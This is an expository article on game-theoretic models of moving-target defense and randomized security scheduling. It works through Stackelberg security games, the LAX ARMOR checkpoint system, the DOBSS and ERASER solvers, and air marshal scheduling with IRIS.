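# Game-Theoretic Models of Moving-Target Defense and Optimal Randomization

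## Why a defender randomizes: the basic games

Moving-target defense changes a system's configuration over time, or between users, so that what an attacker has learned about it no longer applies. The term comes from computer security, but the reasoning applies to any defender who cannot protect everything, such as a police force with fewer officers than roads or a company whose servers all have flaws it has not found yet. Such a defender can keep one arrangement or choose among several at random. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, provides a way to compute the best probabilities for the random choice and how much randomizing gains over a fixed arrangement. The basic models have two players, a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds.

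### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. If unguarded, the first target is worth 10 to an attacker and the second is worth 5. A guarded target is worth nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose also that the attacker has watched long enough to know the defender's habits before he strikes.

A pure strategy is one definite action, such as guarding the first target. If the defender does that every day, the attacker goes to the second target and collects 5. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over actions, from which the defender draws one action each time. Choosing a target by flipping a fair coin is no improvement, because the guard spends too much time on the less valuable target. The first target is unguarded half the time, so the attacker can attack it and still collect 5 on average.

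Let p be the probability that the guard stands at the first target. An attack on the first target yields 10(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second yields 5p. The attacker chooses the target with the higher average yield. This is his best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. The defender therefore chooses p to make the larger yield as small as possible. Raising p lowers the first yield and raises the second, so the larger one is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 10(1 − p) = 5p gives p = 2/3, and the attacker then expects 10/3, or about 3.33, from either target.

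| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Average yield of attacking the first | Average yield of attacking the second | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker also has a best mix. If he attacks the first target one time in three and the second two times in three, he averages 10/3 whatever the guard does. He mostly attacks the poorer target, which the guard covers less often. The two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

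The calculation assumes that the attacker knows p exactly, so the defender could publish it without losing anything. The attacker does not know where the guard stands on a given day. If he found that out each morning, he would collect 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the third, an average of 6.67. That is worse for the defender than never randomizing, so a random schedule that leaks in advance can do more harm than a fixed one.

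*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) sets out the general form of this problem. In a security game, the defender spreads a limited number of guards over any number of targets. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if it is attacked while guarded and one for each if it is attacked while unguarded. The only requirement is that guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender's mixed strategy affects both players' expected payoffs only through each target's coverage probability, the chance that the target has a guard. If one roster covers targets 1 and 2, another covers targets 2 and 3, and the defender uses each half the time, the coverage probabilities are one half, 1 and one half.

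That definition does not require the game to be zero-sum, and Korzhyk and colleagues say that deployed games are not. An attacker may give up on a heavily guarded target that the defender values highly and hit an unguarded one that she values little, and both may be better off. When the players' interests are not exact opposites, it matters who moves first.

### What commitment is worth

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then responds. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008), a paper on the software that schedules police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, uses a small game to show why leading can be an advantage. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

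| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same moment, the leader should play A, because it gives her a higher payoff than B whichever move the follower makes (2 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 3). The follower can work this out, and he prefers C against A. (A, C) is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

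Now suppose the leader commits to B and the follower can see it. He chooses D, which gives him 2 instead of 0, and she gets 3. Committing to B helps her, even though B is worse for her than A in every column, because it changes which column he chooses.

She can do better by mixing. If she plays A and B with equal probability, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he plays D and she averages 3.5. Pita and colleagues stop there, but she can average more. Let x be the probability of A. The follower expects x from C and 2(1 − x) from D, so he plays D as long as x is no more than 2/3. Her average is then 3 + x, which reaches about 3.67 at x = 2/3. Above 2/3 he switches to C and her average is 1 + x, which is at most 2. So no commitment can bring her more than about 3.67. She prefers A, and plays B just often enough to keep him on D.

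The commitment has to be real, because once the follower has settled on D, the leader would like to play A every time and collect 4. A follower who kept watching would notice the change and move to C. In a security setting, the attacker's surveillance helps the defender by giving her a reason to stick to the mix she wants him to see.

At x = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, because C and D both pay him 2/3. If he chose C, the leader would get 1.67 instead of 3.67. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is the leader's best commitment when the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favor. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that this assumption, though it seems strange for a terrorist or a burglar, is mostly a convenience, because the defender can generally shift her mix slightly and make the attacker strictly prefer the action she wants. With x = 0.66,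 for instance, D pays the follower 0.68 and C pays him 0.66, and the leader still gets 3.66. Without the tie-breaking rule there would be no best x, because for any x below 2/3, a value slightly closer to 2/3 would give the leader more.

A wrong estimate of the follower's payoffs does more damage than a tie. Suppose the leader believes he gets 1 from the top left cell, but he really gets 1.1. At x = 2/3 he now prefers C, and her payoff falls from 3.67 to 1.67. Under the even mix, the same mistake would not have changed his choice, because that mix is well away from the point at which he switches. A similar error does less harm in the zero-sum game with two targets. If the first target is worth 11 to the attacker and the defender thought it was worth 10, her mix gives him 3.67 instead of 3.33. In the Stackelberg model, the defender must know what the attacker wants, while the attacker needs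 to know only the defender's mix.

Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), and again in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), that in a two-player game, a leader who commits to an optimal mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously. The leader can always commit to the mix she plays in a given Nash equilibrium. The follower will then choose a best response to that mix, and his equilibrium strategy uses only such responses. If he breaks ties in her favor, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff, and some other commitment may bring her more.

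The tie-breaking rule is needed because, when the leader mixes in equilibrium, the follower is often indifferent between several actions and could otherwise choose one that hurts her. Von Stengel and Zamir also analyze the game without this rule. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games (those without coincidental equalities among the payoffs). They show that this interval, taken as a set, is at least as good for her as the set of her Nash payoffs. It is also at least as good as the set of her payoffs in correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so a defender facing several attackers who react to one another cannot assume she has this advantage.

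In a two-player zero-sum game, the leader gains nothing by committing first, because the Nash and Stackelberg strategies are the same. In the two-target game, guarding the first target with probability 2/3 is therefore optimal whether or not the attacker has been watching. In other games the two strategies can differ, which matters when a defender is unsure how much attackers can see.

### Where the moving target came from

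In October 2008 the US government launched a National Cyber Leap Year to find ways around security problems that looked too hard to solve directly. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates networking and computing research, asked the technical community for ideas and drew five proposed "new games" from the 238 responses. One was moving-target defense, with the motto "attacks only work once if at all".

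NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009) explains why a defender would randomize. Computer systems keep the same addresses, software and settings for long periods, a practice that dates from when designers did not worry about malicious use. Attackers therefore have time to study a system, and an exploit is worth investing heavily in because it will work on other systems too. Authors of malicious software had already learned to alter their code faster than defenders could write signatures to detect it, and the report proposed that defenders adopt the same tactic of frequent change.

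A moving target on this account needs a "space to move" and a "mechanism to move". The space is a range of configurations that all do the same job. They must differ enough that a single exploit does not work on all of them, because identical copies share the same flaws. The mechanism switches the system between configurations, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as a suspected attack. NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) turned this idea into an official definition, describing diverse mechanisms that keep changing to raise the attacker's costs and limit how long any weakness is exposed. According to the Computing Community Consortium, the White House made the moving target a theme of its cybersecurity research plan in December 2011.

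Defenders were randomizing systems before the term "moving-target defense" came into use. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, trace the most widely deployed technique, address space layout randomization, to a 2001 version for Linux. It places the parts of a running program at unpredictable locations in memory, so that an attack relying on a known address fails. Linux adopted it in 2005, and Windows and Mac OS X in 2007. Such adoption is fairly unusual. An earlier survey by the same group had found more than 120 academic papers on moving-target techniques, and Okhravi and colleagues judged that the vast majority of the proposals existed only on paper.

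Later surveys describe the same idea. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and Huang, 2019) describes a defense that continuously shifts a system's configuration and so takes away the attacker's advantage. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compares this defense to a shell game, in which the operator moves three cups until the player loses track of the pea.

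### Scarce guards and stale knowledge

The guard and the moving server both involve randomization, but for different reasons. In the game with two targets, the defender randomizes because there is only one guard. With a second guard, the defender could cover both targets and would have no need to randomize. The attacker already knows everything about the targets, and that knowledge doesn't go out of date. Randomizing would help even if the game were played only once.

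A defender protecting a server may have enough resources, but the system stays the same while an attacker studies it. According to *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), each reconfiguration effectively resets the attacker's information. The benefit therefore comes from change over time, and a single secret random choice that the defender keeps for a year provides little of it.

How much a defender gains by re-randomizing depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a server can run in any of ten configurations, and the attacker has a separate exploit for each but cannot tell which configuration is running. If the defender draws a configuration once and keeps it, the attacker can try his exploits in turn. He gets in after 5.5 tries on average and ten at most, and can then return whenever he likes. If the defender draws again before every attempt, the attacker needs ten tries on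 average, and getting in once does not help him the next time. Redrawing therefore less than doubles the work for an attacker who needs to get in only once, but it leaves one who must return every day with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt.

Real defenders often have both reasons to randomize. The police at Los Angeles airport do so because they have too few officers to watch every road and terminal, but Pita and colleagues give equal weight to attackers' ability to observe a fixed roster over time and plan around it.

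Another difference affects how far results about guards carry over to configurations. In a security game, covering one more target by definition never hurts the defender, but adding one more configuration to the pool can. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of an application that migrates among several computing platforms. An attacker who wants to keep it out of service continuously has to break every platform, so migration adds to his work. If he needs only a moment's control on any one platform, for instance to set off a physical effect, migration makes his task easier, because the application will eventually reach a platform he knows how to break. Against that attacker, the defender does better to stay on whichever platform is hardest to exploit.

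## Los Angeles airport: checkpoints and dog patrols chosen by a game

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to decide where to stop and inspect cars on the roads into the airport. From November they also used it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. Researchers at the University of Southern California built the program, which treats each scheduling decision as a Stackelberg game with the police as the leader.

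The police had asked for randomization, and their old checkpoint routine was partly predictable. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a rotation with some random changes, in which no checkpoint ran on two consecutive days. An attacker who noticed this would know that a road with a checkpoint one day would have none the next. Making schedules by hand was also a burden. Even two dog teams covering seven terminals over two hours have 2,401 possible schedules, and people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns.

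### Rosters, attacker types and payoffs

A pure strategy for the police is a roster, the set of roads that have checkpoints. Five roads lead into the airport, so there are ten possible rosters with two checkpoints. An attacker picks one road or decides not to attack. ARMOR sets up a separate game for every time slot of every day, because passenger numbers and traffic affect what an attack would achieve.

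Because the police do not know what kind of attacker they will face, the model includes several types, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own payoffs and probability of appearing. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of a committed and well-financed attacker, who could do great damage, and an 80% chance of an amateur. The police wanted at least four types in the model but kept the real list secret.

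Police and other security experts supplied the payoffs, because nobody could ask the attackers what they wanted. For a checkpoint, the payoffs depend on the chance of catching an attacker on that road (which falls as traffic gets heavier), the damage he could do by using it, and his type. The experts also wrote formulas, which remain confidential, for turning details such as passenger load into payoffs, so officers did not have to enter new numbers every day. The game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may value the publicity.

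Once ARMOR has computed the best mix of rosters, it draws one at random and shows it to an officer as a spreadsheet. The officer can require a checkpoint at a given time, forbid one, or ask for at least one within a set of time slots. The officer may want such a change because of information the model does not include, such as a tip about a particular road.

Overriding the schedule changes the odds that each road has a checkpoint. Suppose there are three roads and two checkpoints, and ARMOR picks roads A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Road C then has a checkpoint 30% of the time. If an officer forbids a checkpoint there, A and B become the only possible pair, and C is certain to be open. Doing this once does little harm because the attacker does not know about it, but doing it every Monday creates the kind of pattern that the program was meant to remove. ARMOR therefore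 warns an officer who forces an unlikely combination or forbids a likely one, but leaves the decision to the officer.

According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues in *Security Applications*, officers rarely used this power. The researchers think that having it still helped the police trust the system. They learned a similar lesson from the dog patrols. Their first schedules specified the patrols in great detail, and officers disliked them. Officers preferred a looser version that left them room to respond to events.

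### The coverage formula

Jain and colleagues illustrate the four payoffs that a security game attaches to each target as follows.

| | Target guarded | Target unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if the target is attacked | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker's payoff if he attacks it | −10 | 30 |

If a guard covers the target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is −10c + 30(1 − c), or 30 − 40c, and the defender's is 25c − 20. The attacker's expected payoff falls to zero at c = 0.75, so above that level he would rather not attack.

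The defender's choice again comes down to the coverage probabilities, which add up to at most the number of guards. As in the two-target game, she moves coverage toward the target that pays the attacker most, until several targets are equally attractive to him. Call his payoff at these targets E. For each of them,

c × U_covered + (1 − c) × U_uncovered = E,

where the two U's are the attacker's payoffs from attacking the target when it has a guard and when it does not. Solving for c gives

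c = (U_uncovered − E) / (U_uncovered − U_covered).

A target that would pay the attacker E or less even with no guard gets no coverage, because he has no reason to go there. The remaining unknown is E, and the defender finds it by requiring the coverage probabilities to add up to the number of guards. (If this would give some target a coverage above 1, the calculation stops at 1, a case discussed below.)

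In an example with one guard, three targets are worth 10, 6 and 3 to the attacker when unguarded and nothing when guarded. The formula becomes c = 1 − E/10 for the first target and 1 − E/6 for the second. If only these two get coverage, the probabilities add up to 1 when E = 3.75. The guard then stands at the first target with probability 0.625 and at the second with probability 0.375. The third target is worth only 3, less than 3.75, so the defender never guards it.

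Two simpler rules do worse against an attacker who knows the probabilities.

| How the defender places the guard | Coverage of the three targets | Average yield of attacking each | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.67, 4, 2 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to value | 0.53, 0.32, 0.16 | 4.74, 4.11, 2.53 | 4.74 |
| By the formula | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75, 3.75, 3 | 3.75 |

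Weighting coverage by value puts about a sixth of the guard's time on a target that the attacker would not choose anyway. With a second guard, E falls to 1.67, the third target becomes worth attacking, and the coverage probabilities become 0.83, 0.72 and 0.44.

Leaving a target unguarded is right only if the defender has judged its value correctly. If the third target is really worth 5 to the attacker, he can attack it and gain 5. A defender who knew its value could have limited his expected gain to 4.29.

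### Several attacker types and the DOBSS solver

The formula works for one attacker whose payoffs the defender knows. With several types of attacker, a mix that deters one may encourage another to attack. Suppose a guard can protect only one of two targets at a time, and the first type of attacker values them at 10 and 5 while the second values them at 5 and 10. If the guard is at the first target less than a third of the time, both types attack it. If the guard is there more than two-thirds of the time, both attack the second target. In between, each type attacks the target it values more. The defender has to find the best mix in each range and compare the results.

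Computing the best commitment against a single type of attacker is fairly easy. For each target, the defender finds the best mix among those that would lead the attacker to choose that target, and then she picks the best of these mixes. Finding each mix is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to maximize and the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers solve such problems quickly.

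To use this method against several types, the defender first has to merge them into one imaginary attacker, whose actions are complete plans for what every type would do. This step is called the Harsanyi transformation. With eight actions per type, four types have 4,096 joint plans, and ten types have more than a billion. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast on every large case.

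ARMOR's original solver was DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) present in *Playing Games for Security*. It puts the whole decision into a single mathematical program. Its unknowns are the probability of each roster, a switch for each type and target that is 1 if the type attacks that target and 0 if not, and a number a for each type, which stands for the most that type can get. In words, its lines are these:

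1. Maximize the police's average payoff. For every type, roster and target, take the police's payoff, multiply it by the probability of the roster, by the switch and by the probability that this type turns up, and add up the results.
2. The roster probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. Each type has exactly one switch set to 1, so it attacks one target (or takes the option of not attacking). This loses nothing, because an attacker who is willing to mix among several targets must expect the same payoff from each of them.
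4. For each type, a is at least as large as the type's expected payoff from every target.
5. For the target whose switch is 1, a is also no larger than the type's expected payoff from that target. For every other target, the program adds a huge constant to the limit, so that this line has no effect there.

Lines 4 and 5 together make each attacker type choose its best response. In the three-target example, the best the attacker can get is 3.75 and the third target yields only 3, so the program cannot set the switch for the third target to 1. If it could, the police could plan for an attacker who goes to the least valuable target. When a type is indifferent between targets, the program can set whichever switch is best for the police, which is the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

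The program is hard to solve as it stands because line 1 multiplies two sets of unknowns, the roster probabilities and the switches. DOBSS replaces each product with a single new unknown, which turns the program into a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program some unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it exactly.

The method improves on the older one by keeping the attacker types separate. One type's actions don't affect another's payoff, so a joint plan is best for the imaginary attacker exactly when each part is best for its type. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that checking a mix against each type's own payoff table gives the same answer as checking it against the merged table. Four types with eight actions each then need 32 on/off variables instead of one for each of 4,096 joint plans. The problem is still NP-hard, and the solver's work still grows exponentially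 in the worst case.

### Solvers that do not list the rosters

DOBSS avoids listing every joint plan of the attackers, but it still lists every police roster. This was practical for the airport's dog patrols, which had about 800 rosters, but 100 targets and 10 guards would give 1.7 × 10¹³. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) replaced the list with one coverage probability for each target, or 100 in this example.

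This works only if the police can turn any such set of probabilities back into actual rosters. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that they can, provided that any guard can go to any target, no probability exceeds 1, and the total does not exceed the number of guards. One way is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line. With two guards and the three targets above, the first target takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.83, the second from 0.83 to 1.56 and the third from 1.56 to 2. The police draw a random number between 0 and 1, then guard the target at that point and the target one unit further along. A draw of 0.2 sends the guards to the first and second targets, and a draw of 0.7 sends them to the first and third. No target's stretch is longer than one unit, so no target ever gets both guards, and over many draws each target gets its intended share.

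One of their solvers, ORIGAMI, applies the coverage formula directly. It ranks the targets by what they are worth to the attacker when unguarded and assigns coverage from the top down. With one guard and targets worth 10, 6 and 3, it first gives the top target a coverage of 0.4, which lowers its yield to 6, the same as the second target's. Lowering both yields to 3 would take coverage of 0.7 and 0.5, or 1.2 guards in total, so ORIGAMI leaves the third target unguarded. It divides the remaining 0.6 so that the first two yields fall together, adding 0.225 to the first target and 0.375 to the second, for totals of 0.625 and 0.375, as before. ORIGAMI also stops if any target reaches a coverage of 1, because the attacker can always collect his guarded payoff there, and more guarding elsewhere would not reduce what he gets.

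This procedure does not use the defender's own payoffs. If guarding a target always helps her and hurts the attacker, and he breaks ties in her favor, the coverage that minimizes his payoff is also best for her, even when their interests are not exactly opposed.

ERASER, a more general solver from the same paper, keeps DOBSS's switches and best-response lines but replaces the roster probabilities with coverage probabilities. On random games with 20 targets and 5 guards, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. Another version, ERASER-C, handles limits on which targets a guard can cover together. For example, if a guard can only cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 2 and 3 together, no schedule can cover 1 and 3 half the time each and leave 2 open. Kiekintveld and colleagues developed ERASER-C for air marshals, whose flights have to connect, but by 2010 ARMOR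 was also using it.

### How much better than uniform randomizing

Pita and colleagues tested DOBSS on a week of real dog schedules. The largest game had 784 rosters for the police and 8 actions for each attacker type. DOBSS solved it for all four types within 80 seconds. The older method, which merges the types, could handle at most two types within the 20-minute cutoff.

They compared the optimal mix with choosing every roster with equal probability. With one checkpoint and a 90% chance that the attacker was the second of two types, the police's expected reward was −1.72 under the optimal mix and −2.112 under the uniform one. The difference was larger for dog patrols. On one Friday, six teams placed uniformly at random scored −1.47, while three teams placed by DOBSS scored 1.37 and six scored 4.50. Jain and colleagues later reported similar averages over four games: −1.47 for six teams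 placed uniformly and 1.11 for three teams placed by ERASER-C.

The researchers computed all these police rewards inside the model, assuming that the experts' payoffs were right and that the attacker knew the mix and responded perfectly. On those assumptions, the optimal mix could not do worse than the uniform mix, because the uniform mix is one of the options the solver chooses from. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it depends on payoffs that outsiders cannot check. Pita, Jain and colleagues acknowledge in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that ARMOR guarantees the best use of the police's resources only if the rewards are accurately modeled.

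The comparison suggests that weighting matters a great deal when targets differ in value, as the three-target example also shows. It does not show that three dog teams can protect a real airport as well as six. The scoring is also odd because the model gives the police a positive reward for catching an attacker. With three checkpoints, the second type of attacker stays away altogether, so the police score falls as the first type becomes rarer, even though a police chief might well prefer attackers to stay away.

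The police had not been randomizing uniformly either, so Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches for up to 100 days, looks for patterns and then strikes, with one checkpoint, five roads and randomly chosen values. ARMOR's mix gave the police a higher average reward than either a fixed rotation or a random schedule that never repeated a checkpoint on consecutive days. This comparison is fairer because it includes the weakness of the old schedules, but the researchers still invented the payoffs and the attacker.

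Pita and colleagues also tested how much the mix depends on the probabilities of the attacker types, which the police must guess. With two types and two checkpoints, the mix hardly changed as the chance of either type went from 10% to 90%. They did not report a similar test for the payoffs, which matter more according to the formula.

In the airport's records for the same shift in two consecutive weeks, checkpoint 4 was never used in the first week and accounted for about 14% of placements in the second. An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that this road was always open. The model assumes that the attacker knows the real probabilities, but a few weeks of watching would not be enough to learn them.

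### Arrests and later use

By January 2009 the police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. That month they recorded seven firearms violations, one involving 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. They detected 30 drug offenses in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR.

None of this shows that ARMOR caused the increase. Pita and colleagues say that the arrest data did not come from a controlled experiment, and Jain and colleagues add that the number of checkpoints varied. More checkpoints would find more guns and drugs under any schedule. Arrests are also an ambiguous measure. A schedule that deters attackers should reduce arrests, so a rise could mean better detection or worse deterrence. Most of the people caught with drugs or a loaded pistol were presumably not the attackers the police had in mind when estimating the payoffs.

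A proper trial would have been difficult. Jain and colleagues considered alternating the old and new schedules over six months to a year, but the number of travelers and the attackers' plans would have had to stay the same throughout. Attackers would also have responded to the alternation itself rather than to either schedule alone. Pita and colleagues add that a trial might be unethical if it gave travelers less protection than the police could provide. The researchers relied instead on simulations, laboratory tests and the opinions of the police. The airport's police director, James Butts, said that the new placement "makes travelers safer", and his assistant chief told a congressional committee that ARMOR was one reason the airport had become safer. They could judge well how the schedules worked from day to day, but they could not see attacks that the schedules had prevented.

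The six-month trial ended in February 2008 and the police kept the program. Jain and colleagues report that in 2010, after more than two years of use, officers were choosing not to modify the schedules it produced. A later book chapter, *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, describes the airport police as still using the models. The group that built the system wrote all of these accounts. It later built schedulers for other agencies, starting with the Federal Air Marshal Service.

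## Attackers who see little or nothing: air marshals and laboratory tests

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts undercover officers on commercial flights. Jain and colleagues describe IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), a program the service began using on a limited basis in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights.

The airport has eight terminals, whereas the air marshals must choose among tens of thousands of flights a day. A marshal in Los Angeles can board only a flight that leaves from there, cannot take two flights that overlap, and has to return home. IRIS therefore gives each marshal a tour, a legal sequence of flights that returns to the city where it began. It computes the best coverage probabilities with ERASER-C, the solver for guards who cover several targets together.

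The payoffs were also harder to collect. One test week had 2,571 flights, and with four payoffs each, an officer would have needed to enter 10,284 numbers. In IRIS, officers instead rate attributes that many flights share, and a confidential formula turns the ratings into payoffs for each flight. This took 114 entries, and adding flights does not increase that total. A wrong rating affects every flight with that attribute, but an officer can correct individual flights by hand.

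The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities. That is a reasonable approximation for checkpoints, because he can drive around the airport and look at them. An undercover marshal is much harder to see. If the attacker has learned nothing about the schedule, he and the defender effectively choose at the same time, and a Nash strategy might suit her better than a Stackelberg one. She may not know whether he has learned anything about the schedule.

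### Why the two plans often agree

Korzhyk and colleagues show that in a large class of security games, the defender does not need to know whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy. Their proof compares each security game with a zero-sum game that has the same attacker payoffs and sets the defender's payoffs to their negatives. The attacker therefore has the same best responses in both games.

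The defender's best responses take more work. Suppose the attacker strikes target i with probability a_i. Let D_i be what the defender gains from having a guard at target i when he strikes it, and let A_i be what he loses. If she changes her coverage from c′ to c, her expected payoff changes by the sum over all targets of

a_i × (c_i − c′_i) × D_i.

In the counterpart, the formula has A_i in place of D_i. If the attacker there instead uses a mix with probabilities proportional to a_i × D_i / A_i, the A_i cancels and the two sums differ only by a positive constant factor. A coverage plan is therefore a best response to the attacker's mix in the original game exactly when it is a best response to the adjusted mix in the counterpart. The Nash equilibria of the two games match one to one, with the same defender strategy in each pair.

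This extends two facts about zero-sum games to all security games. First, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff. Second, the equilibria are interchangeable, so if the defender plays her strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker plays his from another, the result is still an equilibrium. She therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium he is playing, although her payoff may depend on it.

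The game with one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 5 to the attacker, shows how little the defender's own priorities affect where she places the guard. Suppose she would lose 2 at the first target and 8 at the second. In equilibrium she still guards the first target two-thirds of the time, as in the zero-sum version, but the attacker now strikes it 80% of the time instead of a third of the time. This makes the guard equally useful to her at either target (0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8).

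Under one more condition, that any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is a minimax strategy, and therefore a Nash strategy. For example, a guard who can cover targets 1 and 2 on one trip must also be able to cover only target 1 or only target 2.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose her best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimax payoff. A minimax plan then gives more coverage to each of the targets he likes best under her commitment. She can trim that coverage until each of these targets gives him a tiny amount more than the minimax payoff, while every other target still gives him no more than that payoff. He then still attacks one of the same targets, but each is better protected than before, so she is better off, which contradicts the assumption that her commitment was the best one. The subset condition lets her trim coverage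 at some targets without changing it at the others.

Airport checkpoints meet the condition because each covers only one road. When guards are identical and each can cover any single target, the defender's strategy is also usually unique. Los Angeles police could therefore use ARMOR's schedule without knowing whether anyone was watching.

### Tours that break the equivalence

Marshals do not meet the condition, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. In principle he could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that he would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe him.

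In one example with four targets, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defender, unguarded | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, guarded | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, unguarded | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker never wants to strike target 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather he struck target 1 than target 2. Let p be the probability that she guards targets 1 and 2. He expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2, so he attacks target 1 as long as p is at most one half. Her best commitment is p = 0.5, which gives her an average payoff of 9.5. She guards targets 3 and 4 the other half of the time only to keep target 1 attractive to him.

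If the attacker cannot see the defender's plan, leaving targets 1 and 2 open no longer influences him. She should guard both all the time. He then attacks target 2, and she gets −2. Her Stackelberg strategy is not part of any Nash equilibrium in this game.

The defender loses much more by wrongly assuming that the attacker isn't watching than by wrongly assuming that he is. If she plays p = 0.5 against an attacker who has seen nothing and strikes target 2, she gets −2.5 instead of −2, a difference of 0.5. If she always guards the first pair against an attacker who is watching, she gets −2 instead of 9.5, a difference of 11.5. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker observes her mix with probability q and otherwise sees nothing. In this example, p = 0.5 remains an equilibrium choice whenever 11.5q is at least 0.5(1 − q), which means q is at least 1/24. More generally,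 they prove that a strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash is an equilibrium choice for every value of q. When the Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ, the best plan may be neither of them.

If the guard may cover target 2 without target 1, the defender can cover target 2 always and target 1 two-thirds of the time, so that the attacker expects 3 from attacking either. This is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy, as the theorem requires. Her payoff is 9.67 if the attacker observes her strategy and breaks ties in her favor, but −2 in the simultaneous game. The theorem concerns only which strategy she should choose, and her payoff may still be much higher against an attacker who observes it.

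Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game and checked whether any mixed strategy for the attacker would form a Nash equilibrium with it. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy failed this test in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who mostly fly tours of two flights and have many tours to choose from. But the payoffs were random integers, unlike those of real flights. The difference between the two strategies could be large when the defender strongly prefers one attack to another, as in the example.

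### An attacker with two strikes

The agreement is much less reliable when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as the hijackers of September 2001 did. In the same simulations, when the attacker could hit two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in many games. This held over a wide range of the other settings, even when each guard covered only one target.

Another of their examples shows the reason. The defender has one guard and three targets.

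| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender, unguarded | −11 | −3 | −3 |
| Attacker, guarded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, unguarded | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender even if the target is guarded. A guard is useful there mainly because he may lead the attacker to go elsewhere.

With one strike, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same. She covers target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time, so an attack on any target has an expected payoff of 5/3 for the attacker. With two strikes and an attacker who observes her strategy, she keeps this plan. He breaks the tie in her favor by hitting targets 2 and 3, and her total expected loss is 5.

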